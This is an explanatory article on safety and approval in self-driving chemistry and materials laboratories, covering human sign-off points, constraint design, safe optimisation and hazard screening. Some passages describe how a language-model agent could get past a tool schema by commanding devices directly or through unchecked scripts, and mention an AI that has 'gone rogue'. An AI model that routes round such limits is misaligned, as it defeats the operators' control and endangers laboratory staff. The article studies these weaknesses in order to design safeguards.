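# Safety and approval practices in self-driving chemistry and materials laboratories

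## What is a self-driving laboratory, and where can a person intervene?

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the next experiment from earlier results and automated equipment carries out at least part of it. Chemists and materials scientists use these laboratories mostly for optimisation, which means finding the temperature, recipe or catalyst that gives the most product or the best material. The practice is older than the name, which comes from self-driving cars. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, a review in Royal Society Open Science, date the first published system for optimising chemical reactions to 1988. It joined a robotic arm to an instrument that measures how much light a sample absorbs, and a program adjusted the reagent quantity or the reaction time to raise the yield. Since then, software has taken over more of the choice of experiments,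 and language models have begun to write the procedures. Both changes affect where a person can notice and prevent a bad experiment.

### One campaign, step by step

Suppose a chemist wants the highest yield from a known reaction, where yield is the share of the starting material that becomes the wanted product. She can vary the temperature between 30 and 90 °C and the concentration between 0.05 and 0.5 moles per litre, and she has material for 25 runs. Each run follows a cycle that laboratories call design, make, test, analyse. In the design step, the planner, the software that proposes the next experiment, picks a temperature and a concentration, say 60 °C and 0.2 moles per litre. In the make step, pumps or a robot mix the reagents and a heater holds them at 60 °C. In the test step, an instrument measures the product in the mixture, and in the analyse step, software converts the instrument's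 signal into a yield, say 41%. The planner uses that yield to pick the next temperature and concentration.

A campaign is a series of experiments like this, run towards one objective. The campaign limits are the materials, methods, ranges and budget that the planner must stay within.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) divides the loop into seven steps. One easily overlooked step translates the chosen experiment into commands for the equipment. A sensible choice can still become a wrong command here, for example if "60 °C" is set on the wrong heater, in the wrong units or for the wrong length of time.

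Real campaigns have more variables. Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *La Agente Óptima*, tuned seven at once on a flow-chemistry platform, which pumps reagents through a small illuminated reactor instead of mixing them in a flask. The variables included the choice of catalyst, the light intensity and the time the mixture spent in the reactor. The best of the first six experiments, which were deliberately varied, gave a yield of 30.0%. By the 21st of 23 valid experiments, the yield had reached 58.8%. Results arrived roughly once an hour over five days, and the equipment ran unattended overnight.

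### Fixed automation, optimisers and language-model agents

*The Alchemist, the Scientist, and the Robot* distinguishes standard automation, which runs static protocols, from self-driving laboratories, which change their workflow in response to results. A robot that fills a plate according to a static protocol does the same thing every time, so whoever wrote the protocol could check each step beforehand. The robots inside a self-driving laboratory are usually still of this fixed kind. In most of the systems examined in *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* (Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia, 2026), the robots follow scripts and have little ability to perceive or recover from a problem, while separate planning software decides what to try next.

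That planning software is most often a statistical optimiser, and *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) names Bayesian optimisation as the most widely adopted method. In Bayesian optimisation, a surrogate model uses the results so far to predict a likely outcome μ(*x*) and an uncertainty σ(*x*) for every untested combination of settings *x*. An acquisition function then scores each combination, and the laboratory runs the one with the highest score. A simple acquisition function is μ(*x*) + κσ(*x*), where a larger κ gives more weight to uncertainty and so favours less familiar settings. In the chemist's campaign, the model might predict a yield of 55% with an uncertainty of 3 points for settings close to earlier runs, and 48% with an uncertainty of 12 points for settings far from any tested so far. With κ = 1 the scores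 are 58 and 60, so the laboratory runs the less familiar settings next.

The method selects conditions that nobody has tried, and its score does not account for danger unless someone adds a mathematical safety limit. But an ordinary optimiser can only return values within the ranges people gave it, so it cannot introduce a new solvent or rearrange the steps.

A language-model agent is a language model that plans steps and calls tools, including tools that operate instruments, and its output may be a whole procedure. R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop* describes one such system, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. AutoLabs turns a researcher's plain-language goal into instructions for a laboratory workstation, then checks its own draft for errors in units, timing, solvents and transfers between plates. Its developers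 evaluated it on five benchmark experiments, of which the physical robot fully executed two. An agent's mistakes can be more serious than a chatbot's because, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out, a wrong command to a laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce material or create a hazard.

Laboratories also combine the two kinds of planner. In the flow-chemistry campaign, the agent wrote and supervised the program, and a Bayesian optimiser picked most of the experiments. To explain this division, Möller and colleagues cite a study by Gupta and colleagues that replaced real measurements with randomly shuffled ones and found that the agents performed about as well as before. The agents had apparently relied on what they learned in training and hardly used the data. Möller and colleagues also cite a campaign of 160 catalyst experiments in which a language model made reasoning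 errors that people found only by inspecting its work.

### How much of the cycle is autonomous?

Tobias and Wahab present two ways of grading these systems. The first is a single scale adapted from the one for self-driving cars. It runs from level 1, where a machine helps with a defined task, to level 5, where people supply only high-level research goals. A system counts as a self-driving laboratory from level 3, where it needs people only when something anomalous happens. The second, taken from *Self-Driving Laboratories for Chemistry and Materials Science* (2024), grades hardware and software separately. It depends on the search space, which is all the variables and values allowed in an experiment.

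| Level | Hardware autonomy | Software autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People run the experiment by hand | People set the search space and choose the experiments |
| 1 | A machine performs a single task or experiment | People set the search space; a computer chooses the experiments for one cycle |
| 2 | Machines perform a workflow of successive tasks | People set the search space; a computer chooses the experiments over many cycles |
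| 3 | Machines do everything except restocking, resetting and maintenance | A computer sets the search space and chooses the experiments |

A laboratory needs at least level 2 on both scales to reach level 4 overall, and level 3 on both to reach level 5. No system had reached level 5 when the review appeared in July 2025. The separate scales are more informative than the overall level because they distinguish, for example, a fully robotic laboratory that runs a fixed list of experiments from an optimiser whose suggestions a student carries out by hand. Both are partly autonomous, but they can fail in different places and need different supervision.

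Language-model agents are hard to place in the table. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026), an agent drafted the campaign limits from an expert's requirements, and the expert then reviewed and approved them. The table has no row for limits that software drafts and a person approves. Whether the person or the software set the search space depends on how closely the person read the draft.

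The same campaign shows that "autonomous" may describe only a small part of the cycle. Liu and colleagues connected the agent to a real instrument that separates a mixture and identifies its components by mass. The task was to find which of six oxidant systems, at four strengths each, best converted a simple starting material into a dye. The agent proposed the screen, chemists reviewed it, and people prepared all 28 samples. The agent then decided the order of the measurements, interpreted them and flagged failed samples. It never decided what to mix next, and it didn't choose which samples to skip because the researcher asked for all of them to be measured. To test how well the agent could choose samples, Liu and colleagues replayed the stored data through a simulated instrument. The agent typically reached the best sample at about its seventh measurement, compared with an average of 14.5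 for a random order. The evidence that the agent can choose samples well therefore comes from simulation rather than the physical campaign, which supports only a claim about measuring and interpreting.

Volk and Abolhasani (2024), in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, classify systems by what they leave for a person to do. In a piecewise system, a person carries each result to the algorithm and each suggestion back to the equipment, and can filter out faulty suggestions. A semi-closed-loop system links the algorithm and equipment directly but still needs a person for some step, such as taking a measurement or resetting the apparatus. A closed-loop system needs nobody during the cycle. A self-motivated system would set its own scientific objectives, but none existed in 2024. Volk and Abolhasani also ask laboratories to report running time both with and without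 help. One of their own reactors could run for a month, but only if someone supplied a fresh batch of one ingredient every other day, because it spoiled within two days.

### Where a person can intervene

A campaign offers seven points at which a person can change what happens.

1. Setting the goal. A person decides what the campaign is to achieve. In the flow-chemistry campaign the operator first asked for high yield together with greener conditions, and later for yield alone.
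2. Setting limits. A person fixes the materials, ranges, methods and budget. The same operator supplied files listing the available chemicals, their concentrations and the search space.
3. Approving a campaign. A person accepts the goal and limits once, and the planner then runs many experiments without asking again. Liu and colleagues required this approval and also a separate switch that enabled the agent to act.
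4. Approving one experiment. A person reads a single proposal before the equipment runs it. AutoLabs includes a human review of this kind, and Tobias and Wahab want the people responsible to approve all experimental plans and code.
5. Loading materials. A person fills the vials and puts them in position. The flow-chemistry software refuses to begin until a technician on site has certified the layout of the vials.
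6. Watching the run. A person who follows the experiment, in the room or from a distance, can pause or stop it. In the campaign of Liu and colleagues the longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 samples.
7. Reviewing the result. A person checks the data before the planner or anyone else relies on them. Three organic chemists independently checked the agent's identification of the dye.

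Sign-off is a person's recorded approval before a campaign or experiment starts, and it happens at the third and fourth points. The points can come in a different order. For example, the researcher working with Liu and colleagues raised the campaign's limit from 20 measurements to 30 about 20 minutes after approving it.

Which of these points a laboratory can realistically use depends on how fast it runs experiments. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف*, an Arabic newspaper report, describes PoLARIS, a platform from two American universities that made and measured light-emitting nanomaterials in tiny flowing droplets. It completed 120 experiments in 12 hours, or one every six minutes, varying ingredient ratios, temperature and reaction time. Nobody could consider each proposal carefully at that pace, so the scientists had to use their judgement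 beforehand, when setting the goal and the limits. If a laboratory runs one experiment an hour, someone has time to read the next proposal, at least during the day.

A person who watches and reviews the experiments can also supply facts that the software lacks. In another physical campaign, Möller and colleagues asked their agent for a mixture of ethanol and detergent that would form droplets with a contact angle of 65° (the angle at which a droplet's edge meets the surface beneath it). The agent's program recorded every failed evaluation as 180°, a very bad score. Two evaluations failed only because a lamp behind the droplet had shifted slightly and disrupted the image analysis. The experimentalist discovered this, but nobody told the agent. The optimiser therefore treated a promising group of mixtures as poor ones, wasting a few experiments, until the agent reviewed the results, recognised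 the faulty scoring and, with the operator's approval, started a corrected campaign. A program that scored failed readings as good results would instead steer the planner towards the conditions that had caused the failures.

### Hazards, accidents and misuse

The hazards are mostly those of any chemistry laboratory. If a reaction releases heat faster than its vessel can shed it, the mixture warms and the reaction speeds up, so the temperature rises out of control. Gas or vapour in a closed vessel builds pressure until something vents or bursts. Some chemicals give off toxic gas when mixed, and many solvents are flammable. Waste needs the same care as reagents, since two liquids that were harmless in separate experiments may react in a shared waste bottle. Moving equipment adds a mechanical hazard because a robot arm can strike a person, an instrument or a flask.

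Tobias and Wahab list toxic emissions, fires and explosions as the main risks in chemistry and materials science, and observe that the small quantities typical of self-driving laboratories limit most incidents. Volk and Abolhasani also say that small volumes help contain failures, and add that they let researchers explore conditions whose results they cannot foresee. Each reaction in the dye campaign had a volume of 0.2 millilitres, about four drops. Small reaction volumes do not limit the hazard from the waste bottle, which collects the leftovers of every run, or from reagent stocks beside the machine.

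Tobias and Wahab use "safety" for the prevention of unintended harm and "security" for the prevention of intended harm. A single event can fall under either. In their example, faulty code could cause a cloud laboratory, which runs experiments that remote customers submit as code or structured instructions, to mislabel or misload a material and produce noxious fumes. This is a safety failure if the fault was a mistake and a security breach if a saboteur planted it. The cause affects which safeguards help. A hazard screen, which checks for fire, explosion, toxic exposure or damage before execution, can catch a dangerous mixture in either case. Verifying a customer's identity may deter a saboteur but does not prevent honest mistakes. Tobias and Wahab also count an AI system that has "gone rogue" as a security matter, even though there may be no person who intended the harm.

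## How do laboratories limit what the AI may propose?

In most self-driving laboratories, people choose the reagents, parameter ranges and methods before the planner starts. If a chemist limits the temperature to 30 to 90 °C, this prevents a run at 150 °C even when nobody is supervising. But such limits exclude only the errors that the chemist foresaw and could write down as a rule.

### Four kinds of limit

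Laboratories can write such limits in four main ways, and each excludes different errors.

| Limit | Example | Error it excludes | Error it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow-list | Twelve named reagents | A reagent nobody has assessed, or a command the language model invented | Two permitted reagents that are dangerous together |
| Bounded variable | 30 to 90 °C | A request for 333 instead of 60, because the software confused kelvin with Celsius | 60 °C set on the wrong heater |
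| Forbidden combination | No tetrahydrofuran above 66 °C | Two choices that are acceptable separately but not together | A dangerous combination that nobody listed |
| Typed command schema | Tilt must be a number between −80 and 80 degrees | A missing, misspelt or impossible instruction | A well-formed command applied to the wrong sample |

A separate range for each variable is often too crude. *Bayesian optimization with known experimental and design constraints for chemistry applications* (Hickman, Aldeghi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of water, which boils at 100 °C, and tetrahydrofuran, which boils at 66 °C. If the chemist allows 10 to 100 °C for both solvents, the optimiser may propose tetrahydrofuran at 90 °C. Lowering the maximum to 66 °C for both would prevent this, but would also rule out water above 66 °C. A better rule makes the maximum temperature depend on the solvent.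 Most optimisation software available in 2022 could not apply such a rule and allowed every combination of permitted values.

Rules can also restrict combinations of quantities. In a reaction that Hickman and colleagues simulated, two pumps feed a flow reactor, each at up to 200 microlitres per minute. The total flow must stay between 10 and 310 microlitres per minute, and neither pump may run more than twice as fast as the other. These rules exclude some settings that are within each pump's own limit, such as 200 and 200, which total 400, or 150 and 50, where one flow is three times the other. A laboratory could use the same kind of rule to keep a reactive ingredient below a certain share of the mixture.

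Language-model agents write instructions, so they need limits on the form of a command as well as its values. A typed command schema is a template that specifies which fields a command has, what kind of value goes in each, and which values are acceptable. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (dos Reis and Dravid, 2026) describes one for electron microscopes. The agent sends its request to a server, which checks it against the schema and forwards it only if it is valid. If the agent asks to tilt the sample by 95°, the server rejects the request and returns an error that identifies the field and the limit. The agent cannot get an invalid request through by wording it persuasively.

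dos Reis and Dravid call this "bounded execution at the tool boundary, not safety". The schema permits exposures of up to 60 seconds, for example, and a 50-second exposure could still ruin a delicate sample. Laboratories therefore still need interlocks, approval by an operator and some estimate of beam damage. All the tests used a simulated microscope. The 120 tests of the software itself passed every time, while between 12 and 15 of the 15 tests with a language model passed, depending on the run.

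### The operational design domain

An operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which an autonomous system should operate. The idea comes from self-driving cars, where the domain might be motorways in dry weather. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, expresses it mathematically. A state *x* lists everything relevant about the laboratory at one moment, including temperatures, pressures, the positions of equipment, the amount and location of each material, and how far the procedure has progressed. The domain is the set

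*C* = {*x* ∈ *X* : *c*ᵢ(*x*) ≤ 0 for *i* = 1, …, *m*}

where *X* contains all possible states and each of the *m* functions *c*ᵢ expresses one requirement. A state meets a requirement when the function is zero or negative. A single positive value puts the state outside the domain.

Suppose the chemist runs a reaction in tetrahydrofuran in a 10-millilitre vessel. She might write these constraints:

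- Temperature: *c*₁(*x*) = *T* − 60, where *T* is in °C. At 55 °C the value is −5, which is acceptable. At 64 °C it is 4, so the state is outside the domain even though the solvent is not yet boiling.
- Vessel volume: *c*₂(*x*) = *V*₁ + *V*₂ − 8, where *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the volumes of two liquids in millilitres. This leaves 2 millilitres free. Adding 5 and 4 millilitres gives a value of 1, which breaks the limit.
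- Chemical compatibility: *c*₃(*x*) = *a* + *b* − 1, where *a* is 1 if the vessel contains bleach and *b* is 1 if it contains acid, and each is otherwise 0. Either chemical alone gives 0. Both together, which would release chlorine gas, give 1.

The state has to cover more than the reaction vessel. Bleach from one experiment and acid from the next could meet in the waste bottle without violating the last constraint, *c*₃. The chemist would need a second compatibility constraint for the bottle and a reliable record of its contents.

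The mathematics also cannot establish whether 60 °C is the right limit. An experiment that starts inside the domain can leave it, for example if the reaction heats itself. *Safe-SDL* therefore adds control barrier functions, which correct commands during a run, and a transaction protocol that links each planned operation to checks before and after it. The framework rests mainly on an analysis of existing systems and published benchmarks. *Safe-SDL* does not report a physical experiment comparing a laboratory with and without such a domain.

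### Optimising within known limits

A constraint is known if the software can check it before running the experiment. The volume rule is known because checking it takes only addition. Hickman and colleagues modified an optimiser called Gryffin to handle any known constraint that a user can write as a function. The optimiser first draws random settings and discards those that break a rule. It then adjusts the remaining settings step by step to improve their score, and stops when the next step would break a rule. Another version pulls a forbidden candidate back to the edge of the permitted region.

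These are hard constraints, so they rule out an experiment regardless of its score. A soft constraint only lowers the score, so the AI can still propose an experiment that violates it if the experiment looks promising enough. A chemist might reasonably use a soft constraint for a catalyst she expects to perform badly, but not for a pressure limit.

The modified optimiser stayed within every rule in eight mathematical test problems and two simulated chemistry tasks. This is good evidence that the software works, but little evidence about laboratory safety. The flow reactor task used a neural network trained on earlier measurements instead of the real equipment, and the test could not show whether the rules were the right ones.

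### Limits that nobody knows in advance

Some limits become apparent only when an experiment fails. A chemist may not know in advance which molecules she can make or which conditions will destroy the product. *Anubis* (Hickman, Tom and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to learn these unknown constraints during a campaign. The planner uses one model to predict an experiment's result and another to estimate the probability that the experiment will work. It can multiply the score it normally uses to rank experiments by this probability, or consider only experiments for which the probability is above a threshold.

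In one of the simulations, which used data from a real search for a drug among 270 possible molecules, a more cautious threshold reduced failures but lengthened the search. With *t* = 0.2, the planner found the best molecule after trying 8.3% of them on average, and 28.7% of its attempts failed. With the more cautious *t* = 0.8, 19.9% failed, and the planner had to try 16.2% of the molecules.

The study also helps explain the trouble with the droplet experiment in the previous section, where a program recorded failed readings as very bad results. Planners often do something similar, giving each failure the worst value seen so far. In three of four tests with continuous variables, this method produced the fewest failures. But it also steered the planner away from good settings close to failed ones.

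These methods learn where the limit is by crossing it, so none of them is suitable for preventing explosions, where even one failure is unacceptable. Hickman and colleagues explicitly assume in *Anubis* that violations are "inconvenient rather than catastrophic". In their simulated search for stable solar-cell materials, even the strategy with the lowest failure rate chose unstable candidates 74.8% of the time, compared with 89.7% for random choice. A laboratory can tolerate failed syntheses at that rate.

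### Safe optimisation and its guarantee

Safe Bayesian optimisation is for cases where the planner must not cross the limit even once. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015, starts from settings already known to be safe and tries new ones only if they meet the limit even on a pessimistic prediction.

Suppose the pressure in a closed reactor must not exceed 10 bar. For each candidate experiment the model predicts a pressure μ with a standard deviation σ, and the planner may run the experiment only if

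μ + 2σ ≤ 10.

One candidate has a predicted pressure of 6 bar and a standard deviation of 1.5, so its pessimistic estimate is 6 + 2 × 1.5 = 9 bar and it passes. Another has a predicted pressure of 5 bar and a standard deviation of 3, which gives a pessimistic estimate of 5 + 2 × 3 = 11 bar. The planner rejects this second candidate, despite its lower predicted pressure, because the prediction is less certain. Uncertainty made an experiment more attractive in the earlier yield example, but here it makes an experiment less likely to pass. A planner can apply both rules by choosing the highest-scoring candidate among those that pass. If further measurements nearby reduce the second candidate's standard deviation from 3 to 2, its pessimistic estimate falls to 9 bar and it passes.

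If the model is right and its errors follow a normal distribution, an experiment that only just passes still has about a 2.3% chance of exceeding 10 bar. Across 25 such experiments with independent errors, the chance that at least one exceeds the limit is about 44%. A rule meant to keep a whole campaign under the limit therefore needs a wider margin.

These figures are unreliable if the model is wrong. Suppose pressure rose gently between 30 and 70 °C in the model's training data, and the model predicts 6 bar at 80 °C with a standard deviation of 1.5 bar. If the product begins to decompose at 75 °C and gives off gas, the real pressure could be 15 bar. The standard deviation does not account for this possibility because it measures uncertainty only under the model's own assumptions.

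An unmeasured variable can have the same effect. If the model's only inputs are temperature and concentration, its predictions cannot account for a partly blocked outlet or an impure batch of reagent, either of which may make previously safe settings dangerous.

A by-product that nobody listed is even harder to guard against, because the experiment may obey every constraint. The pressure could remain at 6 bar while the reaction produces a toxic gas that no sensor detects. *Safe-SDL* describes an AI-directed synthesis that made an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended molecule. The instrument identified molecules by mass and could not distinguish the two, so the system continued to the next steps. The synthesis failed and nobody was injured, but the planner had incorrect information about what was in the flask.

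### Checking the whole plan before it runs

Checking each command separately misses errors that arise from how commands combine. If an agent puts 6 millilitres into a 10-millilitre vial and then adds another 5, each command is valid, but the vial overflows. Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in computing in *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly*. An agent may load a dataset and then train a model on columns the dataset does not contain, although each command is valid on its own. They propose that software should validate the entire plan, including the links between steps, before any of it runs.

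Strickland and colleagues also distinguish schema-gated from schema-described systems. In a schema-gated system, nothing can run unless it passes a check against the schema. A schema-described system uses the schema to set out how the tools work, but the agent can also act in other ways, such as by writing its own code. For a laboratory, this difference may matter more than the details of the schema. A tilt limit of 80° offers no protection if the agent can also send commands directly to the motor. Of the 20 software systems they reviewed, only two combined free conversation with an unavoidable check on every tool call.

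The design for validating whole plans is a proposal for computational work, and its developers name testing it as the most urgent next step. Most of them work for Intellegens, a company that sells machine-learning software. They acknowledge that a schema cannot tell whether a plan makes scientific sense. *El Agente Gráfico* (2026), which describes a system for running scientific agents, reports the same limit. Its schemas can confirm that a plan has the right structure, but judging whether the evidence answers the research question takes domain knowledge and experiments.

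A simulation checks more than a schema because it calculates what the plan would do. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, a system from Google that maintains a digital twin of the laboratory, which is a continuously updated record of the equipment and materials, down to the volume and height of the liquid in each well. Before the robot carries out a set of commands, VERID copies this record and runs the commands on the copy. It rejects plans that would draw liquid from an empty well, overfill a container, pipette into a plate with its lid on or make parts collide. In one test, an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough together. The simulator rejected the plan because the tips spanned at least 72.0 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long, and the agent then changed its plan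 to use seven tips.

Delley and colleagues also report a fault that appeared only on the real equipment. An agent was diluting dyes in steps that should each have halved the concentration, but red, green and yellow dye became only 1.4 to 1.5 times weaker at each step. The agent suggested poor mixing as the cause. A human operator watched the video and found that the robot was dispensing at the very bottom of the wells, where dense dye collected and some tips pressed against the floor. After the agent raised the tips by 1.5 millimetres and changed how it mixed the liquid, the dilution factor rose to between 1.92 and 1.99. VERID's simulator tracks volumes and positions but does not model how dye settles in a well.

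These case studies are physical evidence that simulation can catch handling errors. They used only dye and water, so they provide no evidence about hazardous chemistry or whether VERID's chemical compatibility rules work.

To catch a dangerous reaction, a simulator would have to predict heat and gas as well as volumes. In an example from *Safe-SDL*, a planner proposes adding a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts a temperature rise to 300 °C, so the software rejects the plan, and the planner switches to adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. The paper gives no date, laboratory or measurements for this example, so it is better read as an illustration than as a test result. *Safe-SDL* also notes that such predictions are accurate enough only for well-understood reactions. They are therefore least reliable for the new reactions that self-driving laboratories are meant to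 explore, for which the paper recommends conservative assumptions.

### The Model Hardware Standard

Someone has to write limits for every device, and a laboratory may own instruments from a dozen manufacturers, each with its own software. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, is working on a common format called the Model Hardware Standard. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard for scientists* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company opened a research preview of the standard on 27 August 2026.

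According to Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview*, each device gets a driver, a program that translates simple commands such as "get temperature" and "set temperature" into the device's own language. Users describe the device in plain words, either on their own or by answering an agent's questions. The driver uses this description to produce a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce. If a user forgets a limit or states it wrongly, the file will presumably contain the same mistake.

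Anthropic has shared the full specification only with partners, and the announcement does not explain how the driver enforces a limit or whether an agent could reach the device by another route. Both points matter because an agent can save a sequence of commands as a script and run it without reasoning about each step, as Claude did after learning to align a laser. While such a script runs, any protection has to come from the driver or the device.

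Anthropic's partners have used the standard on physical equipment. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran dose-response experiments about three times faster than before. At QuEra, a quantum computing company, an agent developed a controller that restored a laser to its required frequency without human help 99.3% of the time. These results, which Anthropic and its partners reported themselves, measure speed and reliability but don't show how often the limits stopped a dangerous command. Anthropic plans to develop safety evaluations with its partners and says that Claude's physical reasoning still requires expert oversight. At Genentech, for instance, researchers had to explain to Claude that foam in the samples was causing errors it had mistaken for software bugs.

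### What tight limits cost

Tight limits can exclude the best result along with the dangerous ones. *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints* analysed many real-world benchmark problems and found that the best solution to every one lay on the boundary between feasible and infeasible designs. Infeasible here means that a design gives no usable measurement, which is different from being dangerous, but the finding still suggests that a wide safety margin can noticeably worsen results. If the chemist's yield keeps rising until the solvent boils, each degree she stays below the boiling point for safety reduces her yield.

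An allow-list hinders some kinds of research more than others. One materials specialist told Strickland and colleagues that about three-quarters of formulation development is recombining known components with small changes. An allow-list would hardly affect that work, but it would be a much greater obstacle in a search for new kinds of reaction, where the useful reagent may be one that nobody thought to list.

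A limit based on a prediction can also exclude good candidates if the prediction is wrong. In a simulated search for battery materials, Hickman and colleagues kept only molecules that another program scored above 0.9 for the likelihood of finding a way to make them, which left 959 of 1,408 candidates. The planner could not propose the other 449, so the search would not reveal any that the program had misjudged.

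The chemist can set wide limits and let the planner learn from failed experiments when a failure wastes only an hour and a few drops of reagent. If a failure could burst a reactor, she needs evidence or better equipment before she widens a limit, and someone has to approve the change. In the pressure example, she could take more measurements near the refused experiment to reduce the uncertainty. She could also install a reactor that is safe up to 15 bar. The experiment, with its pessimistic estimate of 11 bar, would then pass under the same rule.

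## How are proposed experiments screened for hazards, and what do the screens miss?

Campaign limits exclude dangers that someone foresaw when the campaign began. A hazard screen checks a particular proposed experiment within those limits before it runs. In an ordinary laboratory, a chemist does this while reading the procedure. A self-driving laboratory needs either software that can screen every run or a chemist who can screen a whole plate or campaign at once.

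Automatic checks may not screen for chemical hazards at all. In the dye campaign described earlier, the software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls because, for example, the instrument queue was full, the sample was already queued or the researcher had not yet switched the agent on. Liu and colleagues call these checks "operational rather than chemical" because they control what reaches the instrument, whether or not the experiment is hazardous. Chemists made the chemical judgement when they reviewed the plate design.

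### The steps of a chemical screen

The same plate illustrates what a chemical screen would involve. Each reaction well held 0.2 millilitres of liquid. Half was a solution of the starting material, p-toluidine, in acetonitrile, and the rest was water and one of six oxidant systems. The oxidants included hydrogen peroxide, potassium permanganate and bleach, and the strongest mixtures contained four molecules of oxidant for each molecule of p-toluidine. A full screen of this plate would have five steps.

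1. Identify the substances. Software matches each name to a chemical structure and records the amount and concentration. A name alone is not enough, since a 3% solution of hydrogen peroxide and a 30% solution need different precautions. Each reaction well contained about 0.2 milligrams of p-toluidine.
2. Look up hazard classes and incompatibilities. Most hazard classes come from the Globally Harmonized System (GHS), the international scheme behind the warning symbols on chemical labels. p-Toluidine is toxic, acetonitrile is highly flammable, and oxidants can intensify a fire. Tables of incompatible materials also warn against mixing oxidants with flammable liquids, so this step would flag all 24 reaction wells.
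3. Estimate heat and gas. The solutions are so dilute that the reaction would probably warm them by no more than a few degrees, as the next calculations show. If all the hydrogen peroxide in the strongest well decomposed, it would release about 0.1 millilitres of oxygen.
4. Check the quantity and the equipment. Each well can hold 2 millilitres, which leaves 1.8 millilitres free. Even in a sealed well, the oxygen would raise the pressure by only about 0.05 bar. The waste needs more care because bleach and hydrogen peroxide react to give oxygen, so a bottle that collects both should have a vent.
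5. Pass, refuse or refer. The software lets the experiment run, blocks it or sends it to a person. Here it could reasonably pass the reactions and refer the waste plan to a chemist.

A screen that stopped after the second step would flag every reaction on this plate. The estimates of heat and gas show why the reactions are mild despite the flags. They can also catch a mixture that gets too hot even though the lookup finds nothing wrong.

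If a database has no hazard record for a substance, the laboratory also has to decide whether the software treats the substance as harmless or as unknown. Treating it as harmless would let through substances that nobody has studied, so it is safer to refer any substance without a record to a person.

Software can already do some hazard screening. Edison Scientific's *Molecules* describes a chemistry agent that can check GHS classifications and calculate reaction thermodynamics, including the heat a reaction releases. This is the vendor's own description, and it does not show how many dangerous experiments the agent would catch.

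### Dangerous combinations and new compounds

A list of dangerous substances covers each one separately, so it misses dangerous mixtures such as the bleach and acid in the previous section. The tool documented in OSU NLP Group's *Safety Check*, which a language-model agent can call to check a chemical, has the same limitation. Its example input is a single compound, ethanol. An agent planning a mixture would have to check each ingredient and then work out how they interact.

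A table of incompatible pairs is better but grows quickly. Twelve reagents can form 66 pairs and 220 groups of three, and a hundred can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Most of these combinations are harmless or have never come up, so nobody has written an entry for them. Even a complete table of pairs would miss some hazards, because concentration and the order of mixing also matter. Chemists routinely dilute concentrated sulfuric acid by adding it slowly to water, but adding water to the acid can make the liquid boil and spit.

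Chemists can partly fill these gaps by reporting what went wrong. CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, runs a free library of hazardous reactions that laboratories have encountered and uploads the entries to PubChem, a public database that software can search. In CAS's *Safety in numbers*, a chemist describes an electronic laboratory notebook that warned colleagues of such hazards before they carried out a synthesis, and says this eliminated repeat incidents. This is a developer's own account, but it is plausible because looking up past incidents can prevent repeats.

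New incidents are harder to prevent this way. Stuart (2023) points out in *Mining the Chemical Literature to Support Lab Risk Assessments* that laboratory work is often novel and that the literature chemists use to develop procedures describes the risks poorly. An agent that learns a synthesis from published papers may therefore learn the procedure but not its hazards.

A compound that nobody has made before has no hazard record, but software can still check its structure for groups of atoms that often make molecules unstable, such as peroxides and azides. Such rules are crude. For example, the product of the dye campaign contains two nitrogen atoms joined by a double bond, which also occurs in some unstable compounds. A simple rule might flag the dye as a possible explosive, even though dyes with this bond are widely used.

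Structural rules will also miss an unstable intermediate or a toxic by-product if the software applies them only to the ingredients and the intended product. A more careful screen would predict the likely side products and check them too, although these predictions have the same weakness with new reactions as the simulations in the previous section.

### Estimating heat and gas

A simple calculation gives the temperature rise if a reaction goes to completion and no heat escapes. Chemists call this the adiabatic temperature rise:

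Δ*T* = *qc* / *C*

Here *q* is the heat released per mole of the reactant that runs out first, *c* is that reactant's concentration, and *C* is the heat needed to warm one litre of the mixture by one kelvin, which is the same as one degree Celsius. Suppose a reaction releases 100 kilojoules per mole, the concentration is 1 mole per litre, and the mixture needs 1.8 kilojoules per litre for each kelvin, which is typical of an organic solvent. The rise is then

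100 × 1 / 1.8 ≈ 56 K.

At 20 millimoles per litre, it is

100 × 0.02 / 1.8 ≈ 1.1 K.

In the dye campaign, the other ingredients diluted the p-toluidine solution from 20 to 10 millimoles per litre. At that concentration, a reaction of this kind would raise the temperature in the wells by about 0.6 K, or by less than 3 K if it released five times as much heat.

The calculation can also reveal a danger that a temperature limit misses. In the previous section, the chemist limited reactions in tetrahydrofuran to 60 °C because the solvent boils at 66 °C. A proposed run at 60 °C with a concentration of 0.2 moles per litre obeys that limit, but with the same reaction heat the mixture could warm by 11 K to 71 °C and boil. The screen should refer or refuse the run unless the equipment removes heat quickly enough. Alternatively, the planner could start the reaction below about 55 °C.

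A laboratory that screens a whole campaign at once has to check the worst combination that the campaign's limits allow. The chemist's original campaign permitted temperatures up to 90 °C and concentrations up to 0.5 moles per litre. With both at their maximum, the mixture could reach 118 °C. If that is too hot, she has to narrow the limits or screen the runs one by one, even though most of the permitted combinations are safe.

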